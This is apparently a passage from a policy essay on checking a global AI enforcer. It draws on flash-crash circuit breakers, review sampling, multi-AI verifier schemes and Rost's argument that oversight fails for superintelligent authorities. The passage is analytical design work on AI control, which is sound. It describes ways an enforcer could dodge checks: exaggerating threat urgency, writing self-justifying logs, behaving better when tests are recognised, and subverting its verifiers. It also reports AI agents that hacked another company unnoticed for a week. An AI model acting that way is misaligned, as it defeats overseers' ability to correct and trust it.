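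Finally, the enforcer could avoid checks by exaggerating how fast a threat is growing. If it reports that a threat doubles every hour when it doubles every day, it can skip a check that would have finished with more than six days to spare. The US War Department made a similar claim about urgency when it rewrote General DeWitt's report on Japanese Americans. Rozenshtein expects a president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as an emergency. A council that wanted to prevent this would need its own estimate of how fast the danger was growing.

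### The flash crash

Stock markets have faced this problem for years, because computer programs trade much faster than anyone can supervise them. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the best-known failure. Gregg Berman led the investigation for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market. At about 2.40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the price of the E-Mini, a contract that tracks 500 large American companies, fell 5 per cent in five minutes, then recovered over the next ten.

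One firm's program was selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts and had no rule to slow its sales if the price fell. In the morning, other traders had standing offers to buy about 100,000 contracts. Those offers had fallen to 15,000 contracts by 2.40 p.m. and to roughly 1,000 about four minutes later.

The trouble then spread to ordinary shares. Prices moved so fast that trading firms couldn't tell whether the market was collapsing or their data was wrong, and many stopped trading because either was a good reason to stop. With so few buyers left, hundreds of shares and funds briefly fell to a penny or less. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

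An automatic pause seems to have stopped the fall in the E-Mini. The exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause brought buyers back by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. A committee that reviewed the crash also thought the pause had worked well, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, but warned that five seconds could be too short if a big news event moved the market. That seems right, since a program can place a new order within five seconds, before a person can work out what the news means.

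Trading in individual shares had no common pause that day. Many firms had their own pauses, which began at different times and worked differently, so some firms withdrew while others kept selling. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton, a member of the commission that regulates futures trading, called for standard "deep breath mechanisms".

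In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of five-minute trading halts for individual stocks, according to an SEC bulletin. Berman explains that a halt began if a stock's price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. About a dozen stocks triggered one in the first few months, which let regulators and exchanges study what went wrong. Most of the industry came to prefer a rule that blocks trades at extreme prices and stops trading only if the price doesn't recover. The SEC approved such a rule in May 2012.

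Under the current rules, described in the investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the whole market before 3.25 p.m. stops all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

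IFLR's *PRIMER* reports that Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, wrote that the longer halts give investors time to absorb information, understand what is happening and decide what to do. But nobody decides in the moment whether to start a halt. Regulators and exchanges chose the triggers months or years earlier, and the software applies them immediately.

A global enforcer could use this method for any danger that people can define in advance by a measurement. Its founders might agree, for example, that the enforcer may immediately stop an AI system from copying itself onto more than 10,000 computers an hour without its owner's permission. Prices make unusually good triggers, though, because everyone in the market can see them and nobody has to interpret them. Few of the other dangers an enforcer would face can be measured so clearly. No instrument can show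 how close a laboratory is to making a weapon, for example. Someone who knew the trigger could also try to stay just below it.

Automatic rules can also interact in ways their designers didn't expect. On the morning of 24 August 2015, safeguards on the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. Nearly half the shares that exchange-traded funds owned had not started trading, which made the funds hard to value and helped push their prices down sharply. The falling prices triggered a second safeguard, which halted trading 1,278 times, including 1,058 halts in just 327 funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*.

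Market regulators can learn from such failures and change the rule, as they did after 2010. An enforcer might rarely face a civilisation-scale threat, so its founders would have much less experience to learn from, and the first failure could leave no chance to correct the rules.

All these halts depend on noticing the problem quickly, but some AI systems have acted unnoticed for much longer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI did not learn of it for about a week, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. If a threat doubled every hour, a week's delay would matter far more than whether a council took ten minutes or three hours to vote.

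### Holding first and judging later

A trading halt is a temporary, reversible holding action, like the emergency changes the director-general can make under MIRI's draft. A holding action is useful because it does what must be done immediately and leaves for later the step that would do most of the damage if the alarm is false.

Suppose the enforcer suspects that a laboratory is about to release a virus, and a proper check would take ten doublings. It could destroy the laboratory at once, or wait for the check. Or it could lock the doors, run the check, and destroy the laboratory only if the check confirms the threat. Say that locking the doors costs 2 if the alarm is false and completely stops a real threat from growing. With the other numbers as before, the average harm is:

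| Policy | From real threats | From false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy at once, with no check | 0.5 | 50 | 50.5 |
| Check first, then destroy | 512 | 5 | 517 |
| Lock at once, check, then destroy | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |

In the model, the holding action lowers W from 100 to 2 for the step that can't wait. A check before locking the doors would be worthwhile only if it took less than about 1.5 doublings, so the enforcer should usually lock them without one. The check on destroying the laboratory can then take as long as necessary, because the threat is no longer growing.

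This gives a fairly simple rule for dividing an enforcer's powers. The enforcer could take minor, reversible steps by itself, but would need approval for anything that people can't easily undo.

The result depends on the holding action doing little harm, and the harm usually grows with time. If keeping the laboratory shut does 2 units of harm every hour, after 45 hours the hold has done as much expected harm as destroying the laboratory at once would have. A deadline for the review is therefore as important as permission to hold. An enforcer that can renew the hold whenever it expires has a nearly permanent power to close laboratories.

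Some temporary measures have irreversible effects. Cutting a laboratory's electricity for two days may ruin samples that took ten years to collect, and cutting a hospital's may kill patients. The founders would have to judge each measure, even a temporary one, by what it does to the people affected.

An emergency order also won't halt every threat. The flash crash consisted partly of people's own orders, so stopping those orders stopped the crash. But locking a laboratory's doors won't stop a virus that left in someone's lungs an hour earlier. Slowing a threat often helps, though. If closing an airport made the harm double every ten hours instead of every hour, a check that is worth the delay for up to 6.5 doublings would have 65 hours instead of 6.5.

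*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Having several settings is sensible because slowing a model down disrupts its customers much less than switching it off. But the secretary would still have to give the order, so it could come only as fast as staff could reach the secretary and explain the problem.

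### Reviewing thousands of acts

When an enforcer can't wait for approval, people can still review its actions afterwards, but the review may come too late to undo the damage. A court can order a closed laboratory to be reopened, but if the enforcer has wiped a company's servers, there may be nothing left to restore. Rozenshtein similarly argues that military AI operations may change the situation on the ground before Congress hears about them.

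The number of acts is another problem. An enforcer that blocked one suspicious program every minute would act 86,400 times in 60 days, the length of one extension under Ackerman's escalator. If ten reviewers each examined one case a day, they would review 600, or about 0.7 per cent. The council would then vote on renewal knowing almost nothing about most of the enforcer's acts.

Reviewers could instead examine a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest, which works well for common errors but badly for rare abuses. If 1 per cent of the enforcer's acts are wrongful, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrongful act. If the enforcer wrongly attacked a dissident's computer nine times in 60 days, a sample of that size would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including any of those attacks.

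A better plan would be to examine every act above a certain size, every act that someone complains about, and a random sample of the rest. Someone other than the enforcer would have to draw the sample, and the enforcer shouldn't know beforehand which acts will be in it. The enforcer would also have to identify itself afterwards, so its victims would know where to complain.

All of this requires a reliable record, and the flash crash shows how hard one can be to make afterwards. The E-Mini trades on a single exchange, and regulators assembled its data in a few weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each of which had its own formats and databases, and a dedicated team needed three months to assemble that data. Berman reports that experts told the team it was impossible to reconstruct the trading to the millisecond, so the investigators mostly worked minute by minute. They published their findings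 at the end of September, almost five months after a crash that had largely reversed within half an hour.

Minute-by-minute data was good enough to explain a fall that lasted several minutes. But an enforcer could make thousands of decisions in one minute, and minute-by-minute data wouldn't show the order of events within it. Reviewers might be unable to tell whether the enforcer attacked a computer because it was spreading a virus, or the computer misbehaved because it had been attacked.

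Berman's remedy was a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across the whole market. The SEC had proposed it a few weeks after the crash, and he said he could have given his speech months earlier with such a system. He also thought building it would make firms fix problems they had ignored. An enforcer could keep a similar log from its first day, recording each act, when it happened, and the evidence and rule behind it.

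The 2010 records were untidy, but they came from many exchanges and firms, so anyone who wanted to hide a trade would have had to alter several databases. A global enforcer might have the only sensors at a site and keep the only log, so any evidence against it would have to come from the enforcer itself. If it made an honest mistake, the log would probably contain the same mistake, and a deceptive enforcer could write a log that justified whatever it had done.

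States could reduce this danger by having the enforcer send each entry to several countries as it acts, so that it can't revise the record later. These copies would prove what the enforcer reported at the time, but showing that the report was true would require independent evidence, such as a neighbouring country's network records.

### Could AI systems do the checking?

Other AI systems could check an AI's actions faster than people can. Neyman suggests in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* that several systems could make up the watchman, as three branches make up the US government. One would decide how to keep the peace, another would verify that the action is within the watchman's mandate, and another would carry it out.

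If such a check takes six seconds and the harm doubles every minute, the loss from waiting is only about 0.04 in the earlier model. The check would be worthwhile even if it caught just one false alarm in 1,400. Speed would no longer be a reason to act without a check, and the remaining questions would be how good the check is and how often it blocks a necessary action.

The split helps most if the acting system controls the weapons and refuses any order that the verifier hasn't approved. A fault in the deciding system would then produce a bad proposal instead of a bad strike. But the split would give no real protection if the deciding system could persuade or reprogram the other two.

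The verifier Neyman describes could also miss factual errors. It would check whether an action falls within the mandate, as destroying a bioweapons laboratory clearly does, but not necessarily whether the building is a bioweapons laboratory. An enforcer that misread a vaccine laboratory's purchases could pass this test every time, so some system would have to check the facts as well as the rules.

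Adding more verifiers can reduce mistakes, depending on how many have to agree. Suppose each verifier lets through 10 of every 100 false alarms and wrongly blocks one of every 100 real threats, and suppose their errors are independent:

| Rule | False alarms that get through, per 100 | Real threats blocked, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10 | 1 |
| All three must approve | 0.1 | 3 |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8 | 0.03 |

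Requiring all three verifiers to approve almost eliminates wrongful acts but triples the number of real threats that go unanswered. A majority vote does better than a single verifier on both measures. The best rule depends on whether people fear the enforcer more than the threats it is supposed to stop.

These gains mostly disappear if the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose that five of the ten false alarms each verifier misses in every 100 come from a forged sensor feed that fools all of them. Then at least five in 100 get through even if all three must approve, 50 times as many as the table shows. Adding more verifiers that read the same feed wouldn't stop those five.

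Neyman also considers giving separate AI systems separate jobs, which might make them more independent. One could handle biological threats, another unsafe AI and another negotiations between countries. This would limit the damage one faulty system could do, but the systems wouldn't check each other unless someone gave them that job as well.

Alternatively, the United States and China could each build a watchman. The Chinese one would oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one would oversee everyone else. Different people would build them, probably with different data and certainly with different loyalties, so they are less likely to make the same mistake. But Neyman does not settle what happens if they disagree, such as when the American watchman tries to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tries to stop the American one. If neither may act by default,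 the invasion goes ahead. If either may act alone, two extremely powerful systems could fight each other before anyone in Washington or Beijing knew about the dispute.

Under any of these arrangements, people could still write the rules and change them after failures, as the SEC did with trading halts. They could also examine samples, and test the verifiers by sending them proposals for wrongful acts and counting how many they approve. Such tests would measure c, the share of false alarms a check catches, which is only assumed in the model. The results would be misleading if the verifiers could recognise the tests and were more careful during them.

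Reviewing rules and samples is a more realistic job for people than approving every act, since an official with four seconds to decide would nearly always follow the machine. But some wrongful acts will still happen before anyone finds the fault. That may be tolerable when the enforcer wrongly blocks a program for an hour, but much less so when it wrongly disarms a country.

### When checks fail together

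Tony Rost, who directs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, thinks a large gap in intelligence creates a deeper problem. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost imagines a "bounded superintelligent authority" that is far more capable than any person or institution but has a limited job, such as monitoring threats to human survival. Ordinary governments keep all their other powers and can suspend or dissolve it, and its authority expires unless they periodically renew it. It also sincerely tries to do its job. This is very close to a global enforcer with a sunset clause.

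Rost tests it on six dimensions, drawn mostly from political theory:

| Dimension | Question | Could better design fix the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people assess the reasons for its decisions? | No, this needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
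| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power over them? | No, this needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | Possibly |
| Institutional resilience | Can everyone else cope if it fails? | Possibly |

Design might fix two of the failures, both fairly familiar. The first is that a single authority is a single point of failure, and Rost thinks several systems that check one another could help. The second is that the authority's job may keep growing, for three reasons. Legislatures may give it more work because it does the work well. In a crisis it may exceed its mandate and get approval afterwards because the result was good. And the limits of its job will be vague. Rost would address these with a constitution that is hard to change, crisis procedures agreed in advance, and independent judges of where the mandate ends.

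Corrigibility is harder to classify. A superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting limits it could overcome. Either it wants to accept them, which assumes someone has solved the alignment problem, or it is built so that it cannot escape them, which nobody has demonstrated for a system that capable. Rost allows that such a system might decide for itself that keeping people's trust is worth accepting their control.

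His most important argument is about how the checks depend on one another. A central bank may be secretive about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor, look at the inflation figures and choose someone else next time. When one check is weak, the others still work, because legislators and their economists know enough to judge the bank without relying on its opinion of itself.

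If the authority is far more capable than its overseers, they can no longer follow its reasons, judge its answers or tell whether a penalty is deserved. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination then fail together, because all three depend on people being able to evaluate the authority independently. A charter could require published reasons, hearings and a vote every 60 days, and still give people only one real check, or none.

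This is a conceptual argument without experiments, and Rost considers only a single AI system. He acknowledges that several systems with different goals might improve the results for non-domination and resilience. But people would have to judge whether those systems were really independent and whether the verifier's approval was reliable. If they couldn't, they wouldn't know whether the checks among the machines worked.

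Rost also answers the objection that his test is unfair because its standards were designed for humans. He applies the same standards to existing institutions and gets mixed results, with central banks doing much better than a secret algorithm that helps judges decide sentences. This reply is reasonable, but it shows only that the standards can be used to distinguish between human institutions. Someone who cares mainly about results could still reject the demand that citizens be able to follow an authority's reasoning.

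An AI's speed and its intelligence are separate obstacles to checking it. A trading halt acts faster than anyone can think, but its rule fits in a paragraph, and any trader can check whether the exchange applied it correctly. A superintelligence that took a month over each decision could still be impossible to understand. Writing rules in advance and pausing threats can help a lot with speed, but they help much less when nobody can follow the AI's reasoning.

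People don't always need to follow the reasoning, however. If the enforcer claims that a freezer in Lyon contains smallpox, inspectors can open it and test the contents, even if they could never have worked out where to look. They would also have to make sure the enforcer hadn't planted it, which is ordinary police work. Rost similarly suggests restricting such an authority to areas where people can judge it by outcomes.

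Predictions are much harder to test. If the enforcer destroys a data centre because it expects the owners to train a dangerous AI next month, inspectors can't check afterwards whether the owners would have done so. The enforcer could therefore have more freedom to act on evidence that people can inspect than on its own forecasts. When it has only a forecast, it might slow the data centre's computers for a few days and send in inspectors, who could restore full speed if they found nothing.
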